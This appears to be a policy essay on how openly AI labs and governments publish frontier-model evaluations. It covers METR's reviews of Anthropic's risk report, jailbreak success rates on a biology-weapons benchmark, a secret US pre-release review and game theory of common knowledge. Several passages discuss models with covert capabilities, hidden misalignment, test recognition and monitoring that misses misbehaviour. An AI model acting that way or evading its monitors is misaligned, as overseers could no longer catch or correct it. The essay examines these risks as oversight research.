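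Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets, and what counts as a secret depends on the subject of the test. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that 22 graduates succeeded instead of eight, but it might gain from the prompts and tools that got the best performance out of the model, so companies have a reason to hide part of the method. In tests of automated AI research, the result may also be a commercial secret, because it can show a competitor which uses of AI speed up the work. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions to the assessment that METR published in November.

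Secrecy about methods also hinders safety work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that competitors find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private. Researchers at AI companies therefore learn how others train and monitor their models mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports, which often leave out the practical details they need. If a company withholds a better way of catching a misbehaving model, its rivals may have to work it out themselves.

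Bostrom also lists embarrassment, the harm to a person or organisation when unflattering facts come out. Of these reasons, it applies most directly to a score, because a bad result can reduce sales or invite regulation. A company can hardly give embarrassment as its public justification for withholding a score, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides dangerous instructions or a bad result.

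### Ways to publish part of the evidence

One compromise is to publish scores but not test questions. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, does this for 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 78 reports on individual models by early December 2026. It withholds the questions to keep them out of training data. It finds new attacks through public competitions, in which people have held 8.5 million conversations with 147 models and won more than $1 million in prizes.

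The tracker's biology benchmark measures safeguards, as the chance that one attempt to get help with biological weapons breaks through. In November, it was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt were independent, with success rate p, an attacker would reach an even chance of at least one success after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, or about 24 for Astra and 11 for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies can ban accounts. But the calculation shows why a low rate per attempt is not the same as a safe model. The benchmark also doesn't measure how useful the model would be to someone who got through, so a reader needs a capability result as well.

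Anyone can compare 54 models on this benchmark, and no developer chose which models to include. But readers cannot inspect the questions, so they have to trust that Gray Swan wrote good ones and marked the answers sensibly.

Another compromise is to show everything to a few people and a sample to everyone. If a company thinks its elicitation methods are too sensitive to publish, Reed and colleagues recommend that it show them to an independent organisation, which then states publicly whether they followed good practice. Anthropic did something similar with its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, giving METR an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the argument and describes the redactions in the public version. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

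Cotra wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their judgement, not just a verdict. Outside scientists can then disagree with the judgement, and it becomes harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code, and she still thought that a careful reader's interpretation would be "about as good as mine". Publishing the evidence works less well when readers need specialist knowledge to interpret it or when most of it is secret.

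A company can also publish everything after a delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. Anthropic had closed this gap about four months before the public learned of it, so the announcement gave attackers nothing to exploit. During such a delay, however, nobody outside the company can press for a faster repair. Delayed publication also works only if somebody is obliged to publish eventually, since a company can always find another problem to fix first.

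### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The same report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), provides the best evidence so far of how redaction affects a reader's judgement. It covers the company's models up to July 15 and assesses three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low".

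It supported that estimate with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harm without being noticed. It also claimed that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of how it trained and tested the models, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment occurred. The safeguards include automated monitoring of models' behaviour when Anthropic's own staff use them. In a section on limitations, Anthropic conceded that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believed.

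Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Because they had begun before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, the company could still veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

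Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the alignment training or the safeguards, so they relied on something close to the first claim in Anthropic's argument and much less on the others. Limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as soon as a developer trains a more capable system, while good monitoring could still help.

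Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. An estimate of "low" from these methods is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

They had also read examples that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and these made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions would therefore have left someone who read only the published report with too favourable a view of the monitoring.

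This does not show that Anthropic was trying to look better. Examples of what a monitoring system missed could help somebody evade it, and that is a legitimate reason to withhold them. The company also disclosed much that was unflattering in the same report, such as the gap in its biology filters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several more admissions, including a case where unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. But a redaction can mislead readers whatever the motive. Anthropic could have corrected the impression without publishing any examples, by stating that the evidence it withheld was less favourable than the evidence it published.

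Readers learned this from METR instead, and only because Anthropic allowed the sentence to remain. They still cannot tell how much weaker the monitoring was. A legislator deciding whether to require better monitoring can cite METR's statement that there is a problem, but has no examples to ask the company about.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the same risk report, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more specific than the one in October.

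## Evaluation behind closed doors: the US framework of 2026

Anthropic redacted its risk report, but anyone can read the report's conclusions and METR's objections to them. The US government keeps the results of its own frontier-model tests secret, and in October 2026 officials also refused to release the rules of the testing programme.

### The terms of the order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview raised alarm about AI-assisted hacking. Section 3, which deals with the release of frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier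 model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which CAISI is part of.

The benchmark covers only hacking. The invented company's biology trial would not make its model a covered one, however worrying the result.

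Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may never learn how its model scored. In a letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) treats this as the NSA director's choice, though the order's wording is ambiguous.

The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The public may have to wait much longer than 30 days for access. Section 3 expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

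Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can choose whether to hand over access but not whether their models get the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes his complaint that the NSA applies it with a benchmark "you can’t see or contest". The order doesn't explain how the NSA would test an unreleased model whose developer refused to cooperate, so in practice such a developer could probably avoid the label until release.

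### One model followed through the process

Suppose the invented company builds a new model that is good at hacking. Suppose the NSA's benchmark consists of 20 simulated attacks, and a model is covered if it completes ten. (The real figures are secret.) The company decides to take part.

| Step | What the company knows | What officials know | What trusted partners know | What everyone else knows |
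|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company asks whether the model is covered | Its own test results | The benchmark, the threshold and whatever the company tells them | Nothing | Nothing |
| The model completes 11 attacks, and the NSA's director designates it | That the model is covered, and perhaps the score | The score and how close it was | Nothing | Nothing |
| Officials use the model for 30 days | What officials choose to pass on | What the model can do to systems they care about | Nothing | Nothing |
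| The company and officials choose the partners | The list | The list | That they are on it | Nothing |
| The partners receive the model | What partners report back | What partners or the company report | What the model finds in their own systems | The company's transparency report |
| The company releases the model to everyone | The same, plus customers' experience | The same | The same | The system card and their own use of the model |

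The public first gets information at the fifth step, because California's SB 53 requires a transparency report even for a release to partners. The company could not include a classified NSA score in that report, so a reader might learn that the company considers the model strong at hacking, but not whether the government agrees.

The company could instead have refused to take part, and the order would not have stopped it from releasing the model. But the government has other powers, and after the events of June a developer might well hesitate to decline a voluntary review. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework, describes a directive that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued to Anthropic on June 12. The directive led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. According to the complaint,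 the bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had used to control access to an AI model before. Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to unnamed trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted.

### The unpublished framework

The deadline for the framework was August 1, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On August 3, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but the White House would not publish it. The official reportedly acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through it with several large technology companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House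 won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details.

People briefed on White House meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarises their account. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define either term clearly. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with a log of who uses it, and even the company's employees have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.

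The framework leaves out models with public weights. This is a large gap if the aim is to find dangerous hacking ability before release, since nobody can recall these models afterwards. The administration was considering extending the framework to these models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, had asked for the text on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It also asked which companies were taking part and what law the government was relying on, and it asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws set up under the same order. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, which it accepted were classified.

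On September 1 Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, and asked the court to order quick disclosure. One reason was that legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were due to expire on September 30. GOLD EAGLE depended on those protections, and Protect Democracy wanted Congress to know how the programme worked before deciding whether to renew them. It also argued that developers were releasing new models every few weeks, so officials would have applied the hidden rules several times before a court ruled on an ordinary timetable.

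The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government replied on October 30 that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

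Even without the text, the index shows that the messages to companies run from June 25 to September 17. Officials were therefore already clearing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework, when the written rules were unfinished. The government says it withheld the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies propose many of the partners themselves.

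The government gave several legal grounds for withholding the framework. It cited a FOIA exemption for material properly classified to protect national security, and warned in its letter of "grave damage" from disclosure. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or somebody may have classified all or part of the document later. The government also cited an exemption that protects internal deliberation and presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued in August that the agencies carrying out the order do not have executive privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed by November 6.

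Groups that seldom agree also pressed for publication. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards and requirements and to know how the review works. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators had asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators also wanted Congress to help write a public framework into law.

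### Whether CAISI stopped publishing

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. Unnamed sources told the Journal that CAISI was told to "pause" public reports while the government implemented the order, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

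Later accounts often treat the halt as a fact. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, for example, lists it as the third in a series of steps that weakened CAISI. In April, the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page section about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These steps make the Journal's report more plausible but do not confirm it. In his letter of June 26, Senator Ted Budd referred more cautiously to "reports" of the instruction and asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI's research appear "to the extent possible".

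If there was a complete halt, it ended by July 23, when CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared a week after the model's release and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. One of the tests measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

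The assessment did not name the US models, so readers could learn that a particular Chinese model was well behind, but not which US model was best at hacking or how far apart the US models were. One publication is not enough to show a policy of naming only foreign models, since it is also consistent with a pause that officials relaxed after six weeks.

On November 24, CAISI also asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, and the centre now calls itself CAISSI.) The guidance may help other evaluators run better trials, but it is not a substitute for a report on what a particular model can do. On the available evidence, officials probably did tell CAISI to pause its reports in June, and it has published at least one model assessment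 since. That assessment does not show whether CAISI can again publish results for named American models.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test tasks. Someone who could read the NSA's tasks would learn which kinds of attack it looks for and, by elimination, which it may overlook. If any of the tasks used unpatched flaws in real systems, publishing those tasks would reveal the flaws to attackers. Developers could also train their models on published tasks.

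Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. If a company knew that ten successes out of 20 would make its model covered, it might submit the model with a weak harness so that it scored only nine. But an evaluator can counter this by doing its own elicitation, and publishing the threshold lets everyone judge whether it is sensible. Publishing the review procedure would help an attacker very little. In The Daily Signal, Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

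Companies may also share more information when they trust officials to keep it private. A voluntary programme depends on that trust, because a developer that fears leaks can decline to take part. The order therefore promises confidentiality and protection for intellectual property. The withheld messages suggest that companies gave officials lists of their customers. A senior official has said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the legal protections for companies that share information.

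This is a good argument for protecting what companies submit, but secrecy about the rules may discourage companies from taking part. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worried that firms outside the August briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

Officials can also act on a confidential result without causing alarm. If the NSA found that a model could break into a common hospital system, keeping the finding secret for a month would give hospitals time to fix the system. But as with flaws in a company's safeguards, this reason for secrecy no longer applies once the repairs are finished.

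The administration has also defended its silence by saying that the framework is still evolving. But AI companies frequently revise their safety policies and publish each version, so the administration could likewise publish the current framework with a date on it.

### The case against it

A secret test can be wrong without anyone outside noticing. In the invented benchmark, a model whose true success rate is 40% should fall below the threshold of half. But the chance that it completes at least ten of 20 independent attacks is

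Σ C(20, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 20, ≈ 0.24.

About a quarter of the time, then, the NSA would designate a model that should have passed. A model with a true rate of 60% would escape designation about 13% of the time. Anyone who knew that the model had completed 11 attacks against a threshold of ten would see that the result was close and ask for more runs. A company told only that its model is covered cannot do this. The company also could not use the order to challenge the decision in court, because the order creates no enforceable right.

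The NSA's test may also have faults common in evaluations, such as an impossible task or a poor harness. Outside researchers often find such problems when they can read about a test. The NSA's skilled staff can check their own work, but they have less reason than a critic to look for mistakes.

The Federation of American Scientists has raised a related objection, that one agency both sets the standard and applies it. Formally, the NSA sets the standard with the Treasury and CISA. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, so CISA may have little ability to check the NSA. One remedy would be to separate the two jobs, for example by having CAISI write the tasks or review the NSA's scoring. CAISI staff with security clearances could do this without making the tasks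 public.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. A bank that gets a strong hacking model a month before its rivals can repair its systems first, and a software company can build a product around the model. Officials help decide who gets early access, but outsiders don't know who the partners are or the criteria for choosing them. Protect Democracy argues that the administration has a record of rewarding and punishing companies. One reason for concern, reported by Gizmodo, is that earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". None of this is evidence that anyone has chosen a trusted partner improperly, but if someone has, the records that could reveal it are probably among the 28 messages the government is withholding.

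ARI and its co-signatories worry about a less deliberate kind of favouritism. If only the largest AI companies see the framework, they can plan for it and suggest changes, while smaller developers have to guess what it says. Over time the rules may come to suit the companies that helped shape them.

Finally, secrecy makes the programme hard for legislators to oversee. Officials can brief members of Congress on classified material, but according to Protect Democracy's complaint, Congress, like the public, had not seen the rules by September. A private briefing would also leave out independent evaluators and the state legislators who are writing their own laws on frontier models. After the break-in at Hugging Face, evaluators wanted to know how to test for that kind of behaviour. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident on August 26, but nobody outside the programme could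 tell whether the federal review looked for the same behaviour.

Much of this criticism does not call for the NSA's test tasks to be published. Chilson, the 28 organisations and Protect Democracy all accept some secrecy and mainly want the procedure published. They have the better argument on this, because the procedure would help critics and smaller developers much more than it would help attackers. Whether to publish the partners' names is a harder question. The names could show attackers which organisations have had a head start on repairs and which have not, but an investigator would need them to find favouritism. A congressional committee or an inspector general could check the names in private, without giving attackers a list.

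### What Britain publishes

UK AISI works with many of the same companies and faces many of the same risks, but it publishes much more. It published its results for Claude Mythos Preview under the model's name, as well as an account of the July incident in its own tests. Americans who want government figures on how well a leading American model can hack may therefore have to rely on the UK's.

UK AISI also reports on open-weight models, which the American framework leaves out. Its work on trends includes hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute chose each because it was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released. In July 2026 the institute planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were public. It uses the same four difficulty levels and the same kind of simulated network for each model, so readers can follow the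 gap between open and closed models over time.

However, the British institute is selective about what it publishes. It decides which models and tests to write about, and readers can't tell how many it leaves out. The same work draws on internal testing from 2025, so the institute apparently holds some results for months before publishing them, and it may never publish others. It also has good reason to keep private what OpenAI and Anthropic have told it about weaknesses in their filters.

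## Why common knowledge differs from many people knowing

A classified briefing can give an official all the facts in a published report and more, but it may leave her unsure who else knows them. Since the 1960s, philosophers and economists have worked out why that uncertainty matters when people need to act together.

### Private, mutual and common knowledge

In the invented company's trial, the model raised the success rate on a sensitive laboratory task from 20% to 55%. An official who knows these figures, but doesn't know whether anyone else does, has private knowledge. If the company tells 100 legislators separately, they have mutual knowledge, which means that all of them know the figures but each might think she is the only one. If the company reads out the figures to all 100 in one room, the legislators have common knowledge. Each then knows the figures, knows that the others know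 them, knows that the others know she knows them, and so on.

Nobody can think through an endless list of thoughts about other people's thoughts. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in his 1969 book *Convention*, which explains how people keep to shared practices such as a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), he started from a public fact, such as the announcement in the room. Everyone has reason to believe that the announcement was made, that it is true, and that everyone else has reason to believe it was made. If the listeners also know that they share background information and reason alike, all the further levels follow, and they can work out as many as they need.

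In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) defined common knowledge mathematically and used the definition to prove a theorem. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then receive different information about an event. If their new probabilities for the event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. They can differ if each person only knows the other's probability. Aumann's example of this also works with a company and a regulator considering four equally likely possibilities.

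| Possibility | Is the model dangerous? | What the company's tests leave open | What the regulator's tests leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A or B | A, B or C |
| B | No | A or B | A, B or C |
| C | No | C or D | A, B or C |
| D | Yes | C or D | D only |

If the truth is A, the company puts the chance of danger at one half and the regulator puts it at one third. Each understands how the other's tests work, so each can work out the other's figure, yet they still disagree. But the regulator cannot rule out C, and if the truth were C, the company would not know whether the regulator's figure was one third or one.

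Now suppose the regulator announces its figure of one third. The company learns nothing new about the model, because it had already ruled out D, but the regulator now knows that the company has ruled out D. If the truth were C, the company would now be sure of C and would put the chance of danger at zero. When the company announces that its figure is still one half, the regulator can rule out C and raises its own figure to one half. They reach agreement because the regulator announced something the company already knew.

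### What public events add

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, used the same idea to explain ceremonies, rallies and mass advertising. He focused on coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part only if others do. For example, people may want to join a protest only if the crowd is large enough to make arrests unlikely. A message that reaches each of them separately does not solve the problem. Chwe gives the example of two colleagues at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to invite them for a drink. Each would get off only if the other did. Even if both hear the shout, they may stay on the bus because neither is sure that the other heard.

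A public event solves the problem by "letting audience members know what other audience members know". Chwe found that most advertisements during the Super Bowl, the most-watched American sports broadcast, were for products that people want more when others want them too. Companies that sell such products also pay more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes, where each viewer knows that many others are watching. Chwe notes that censors typically crack down hardest on public communication, so they seem to understand the principle too.

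Experiments suggest that people respond to the difference. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes an online game in which players could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one. About 15% tried to cooperate when they knew that cooperation would pay but not whether their partner knew. About 50% did when they had some knowledge of what their partner knew, and 85% did when a loudspeaker told both players that cooperation would pay.

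De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested how people reason about common knowledge. When participants read about two characters who saw an event together, their average confidence that the characters knew about it was 87.7%. It fell to 76.2% for beliefs with two levels of "she knows that he knows", and only slightly further, to 72.5%, for six levels. When asked about beliefs of any depth, 63.3% of participants accepted them, but 23.3% did so even when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. People who follow AI evaluations closely may make a similar mistake if they assume that a result they have all read is common knowledge outside their field.

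### Two developers and a dangerous capability

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each must decide, without consulting the other, whether to release its model. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both developers do best if both hold back. A developer that holds back alone loses its customers and prevents nothing, while one that releases gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other does.

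Officials know about the danger and brief the developers privately. Each briefing reaches its developer with probability q, independently of the other, and a developer that hears nothing releases its model. A briefed developer that expects the other to hold back if briefed will receive 4 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so holding back pays 4q on average. It is worth doing only if

4q ≥ 3, so q ≥ 0.75.

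If q is 0.6, both developers learn of the danger 36% of the time. They still release even then because neither is confident enough that the other knows.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that confirming receipt of the news can make things worse. Suppose that only A learns of the danger directly, and it sends B a message that has a 1% chance of getting lost. A is 99% sure that B will receive the message, so it can hold back. Now suppose the developers' computers automatically confirm every message and every confirmation, again with a 1% chance of failure each time. If A receives no confirmation, either its message was lost (a 1% chance) or B's reply was (0.99%). It is then slightly more likely than not that B knows nothing, so A releases. If B has the message but hears nothing more, its own reply may have been lost, in which case A will release, so B releases too. The same reasoning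 applies however many confirmations arrive, so neither developer ever holds back.

Real people would not behave like this. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that people can coordinate after a few messages because they do not assume that everyone is perfectly rational. He also doubts that anyone ever achieves common knowledge in the strict sense. Two people looking at the same mast can't be certain that it looks equally tall to both of them, and such small doubts add up as they think about each other's thoughts. Other philosophers dispute this.

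For most purposes, a weaker concept is enough: common p-belief, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined in 1989. In a group, a fact is common p-belief when each member puts its probability at p or higher, is at least that confident that the others do the same, and so on through every further level. When both developers have received a briefing, each believes with probability q that the other has too, so it is common q-belief between them that both know. They can coordinate on holding back if q is at least 0.75. A news report that each developer is 95% likely to have seen would therefore be public enough for them to coordinate, even though neither could be certain that the other had seen it.

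A public announcement lets each developer be confident that the other knows of the danger, which private briefings do not. But it does not guarantee that they will hold back. If each expects the other to release anyway, each does better to release as well, so both releasing is still an equilibrium. A will hold back only if it is at least 75% sure that B will too, and knowing that B has heard the news is not enough to make it that sure.

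The payoffs in this example also make cooperation fairly easy, since a developer gains nothing by releasing while the other holds back. Suppose instead that releasing alone had a payoff of 5 because the developer would have the market to itself. Each developer would then do better to release whatever the other did, and making the danger common knowledge would not help. The payoffs would have to change. With a penalty of more than 1 for releasing, a developer would do better to hold back if the other did too, and with a penalty of more than 3, it would do better to hold back whatever the other did. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers or the resignation of important staff. The case for public disclosure therefore depends partly on what developers would do if they were assured that the others would hold back. A shared warning may be enough if they would all hold back too, but if each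 would rather release alone, disclosure helps only if it leads other people to penalize release.

### From a published result to pressure

Beth Barnes of METR gave an early version of the case for evaluations in a 2023 talk. She reasoned that someone who builds a catastrophically dangerous system probably does not intend harm. They may wrongly believe the system is safe, or they may know the risk but think somebody else will build something dangerous if they do not. A good evaluation can correct the mistaken belief by showing what the model can do. It can also reduce competitive pressure if the test is specific enough for developers to agree beforehand what they will do when a model reaches a certain result. Each developer then has less reason to fear that the others will go ahead.

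In the two-developer example, such an agreement would give each developer a reason to expect the other to hold back, which the announcement alone does not. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes one version, in which all frontier developers would pause certain research and development whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. They would resume only after analysing the capability and putting adequate precautions in place. One obstacle Barnes saw to such agreements is that evaluations depend partly on the evaluator's judgement, which developers may not trust.

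Neither scheme strictly needs the general public. The argument that publication creates pressure for safety measures includes more people and has more steps:

1. Legislators, customers, journalists and employees see the result.
2. They believe it and draw roughly the same conclusion from it.
3. They expect others to have done so too.
4. They can then act together in ways that make it costly to release a model without safeguards.

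Few people read system cards. A report on a company's website is available to everyone, but hardly anyone can assume that others have read it, so it may produce little common knowledge by itself. Journalists and experts produce much of that knowledge by turning the report into a simpler story that many people see at once, and the simpler version becomes common knowledge. The invented company's result might reach the public as "AI doubles success at making bioweapons", although the graduates performed a harmless task. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, was news in itself.

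Aumann notes that when two people tell each other their probabilities, those probabilities become common knowledge only if the two trust each other. A developer that publishes a reassuring score has an obvious interest in being believed, and one that publishes an alarming score may seem to be advertising its model's power. Distrust can therefore keep a public announcement from creating common knowledge. Suppose both developers in the example hear an announcement, and each finds it credible with probability 0.6, independently of the other. A developer that believes it is then only 60% sure that the other does, which is less than the 75% needed to hold back, so both release. An evaluator that people of different political views trust would help more than wider publicity.

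In Lewis's account, listeners must know that they reason alike. Chwe similarly says that people need a shared system of symbols to know how others understand a message. A score of 73% on hacking tasks meets this condition poorly, because one legislator may find it alarming, another may find it unimpressive, and neither can guess what the other thinks. A capability threshold that a company published in advance is easier to interpret, because when a model crosses it, readers know what the company said the result would mean and know that others can look this up. Companies therefore have a reason to publish thresholds early, even when they have to withhold details of their tests.

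People can also give a public result too much weight. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want both to judge a situation correctly and to act as others do. A more accurate public signal always helps these people if they have no useful information of their own, but it can make them worse off if they do, because each person relies on the signal partly to predict what the others will do.

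In their model, a signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision α, each person's own information has precision β, and r measures how much people care about matching others, then everyone gives the public signal a weight of

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

Suppose a published test score has precision 1 and each specialist's own evidence about the model has precision 16. A specialist who cared only about the truth would set r at zero and give the score a weight of 1/17, or about 6%. If r is 0.75, the weight rises to 1/5, or 20%. The average squared error of the specialists' judgements is then

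0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 1/16 = 0.08,

compared with 1/16, or 0.0625, if nobody had published the score. Publication has made their judgements worse.

The example depends on rather extreme numbers, however. If the published score were as precise as each specialist's own evidence, the error would fall to about 0.043. In this model, making a public signal slightly more precise can do harm only when private information is more than eight times as precise as the signal. In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, the economist Lars Svensson argued that the model supports transparency. Most legislators and customers have very little evidence of their own about a model's capabilities, so the danger applies mainly to specialists and rival developers. Publishing more precise results, with the number of attempts and the range of error, would reduce that danger and help them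 judge how much weight to give the results.

**Expecting others to agree.** Suppose 70 of the 100 legislators would vote to require filters on models with dangerous biology skills, but each believes that only 30 would. None of them introduces a bill, because they all expect it to fail. A hearing at which they said what they thought, or a published survey of their views, would do more to correct this mistake than publishing the company's trial, which would show what the model can do but not how many legislators support filters. Pollsters ordinarily ask people for their own views on AI risk. To find out whether a concern is common knowledge, they would also have to ask what people think others believe, and what they think others assume they believe.

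Legislators who know that they agree still need a bill they can pass, and customers still need another product they can buy. Without these, a public warning may have no effect on the developer. Repeated warnings could even reduce the pressure on developers. If several companies announce that their models have crossed a threshold and nothing happens to any of them, everyone learns that everyone else has put up with it. Common knowledge can also help people coordinate on something harmful. De Freitas and colleagues list bank runs and panic buying among the possible results of reasoning about what others know. In AI, the equivalent might be developers rushing to release models before new rules arrive.

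### Whether publication speeds up a race

Competitors who hear that a model has a dangerous capability also learn that the capability is possible, and they may put more money into building it. Barnes acknowledged this risk in her talk, where she worried that people would try to raise a score even when it measured something bad. She answered that evaluators would do little harm as long as they added only a little to what developers and the public were already doing to improve models.

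In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote the fullest early defence of sharing such information. He argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security or other precautions, and that even careful developers may wrongly assume, for example, that a model cannot tell a test from real use. He expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be one of the main things that would persuade governments to act, at least until a serious accident. He also argued that better public understanding would make reckless policies harder to defend. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

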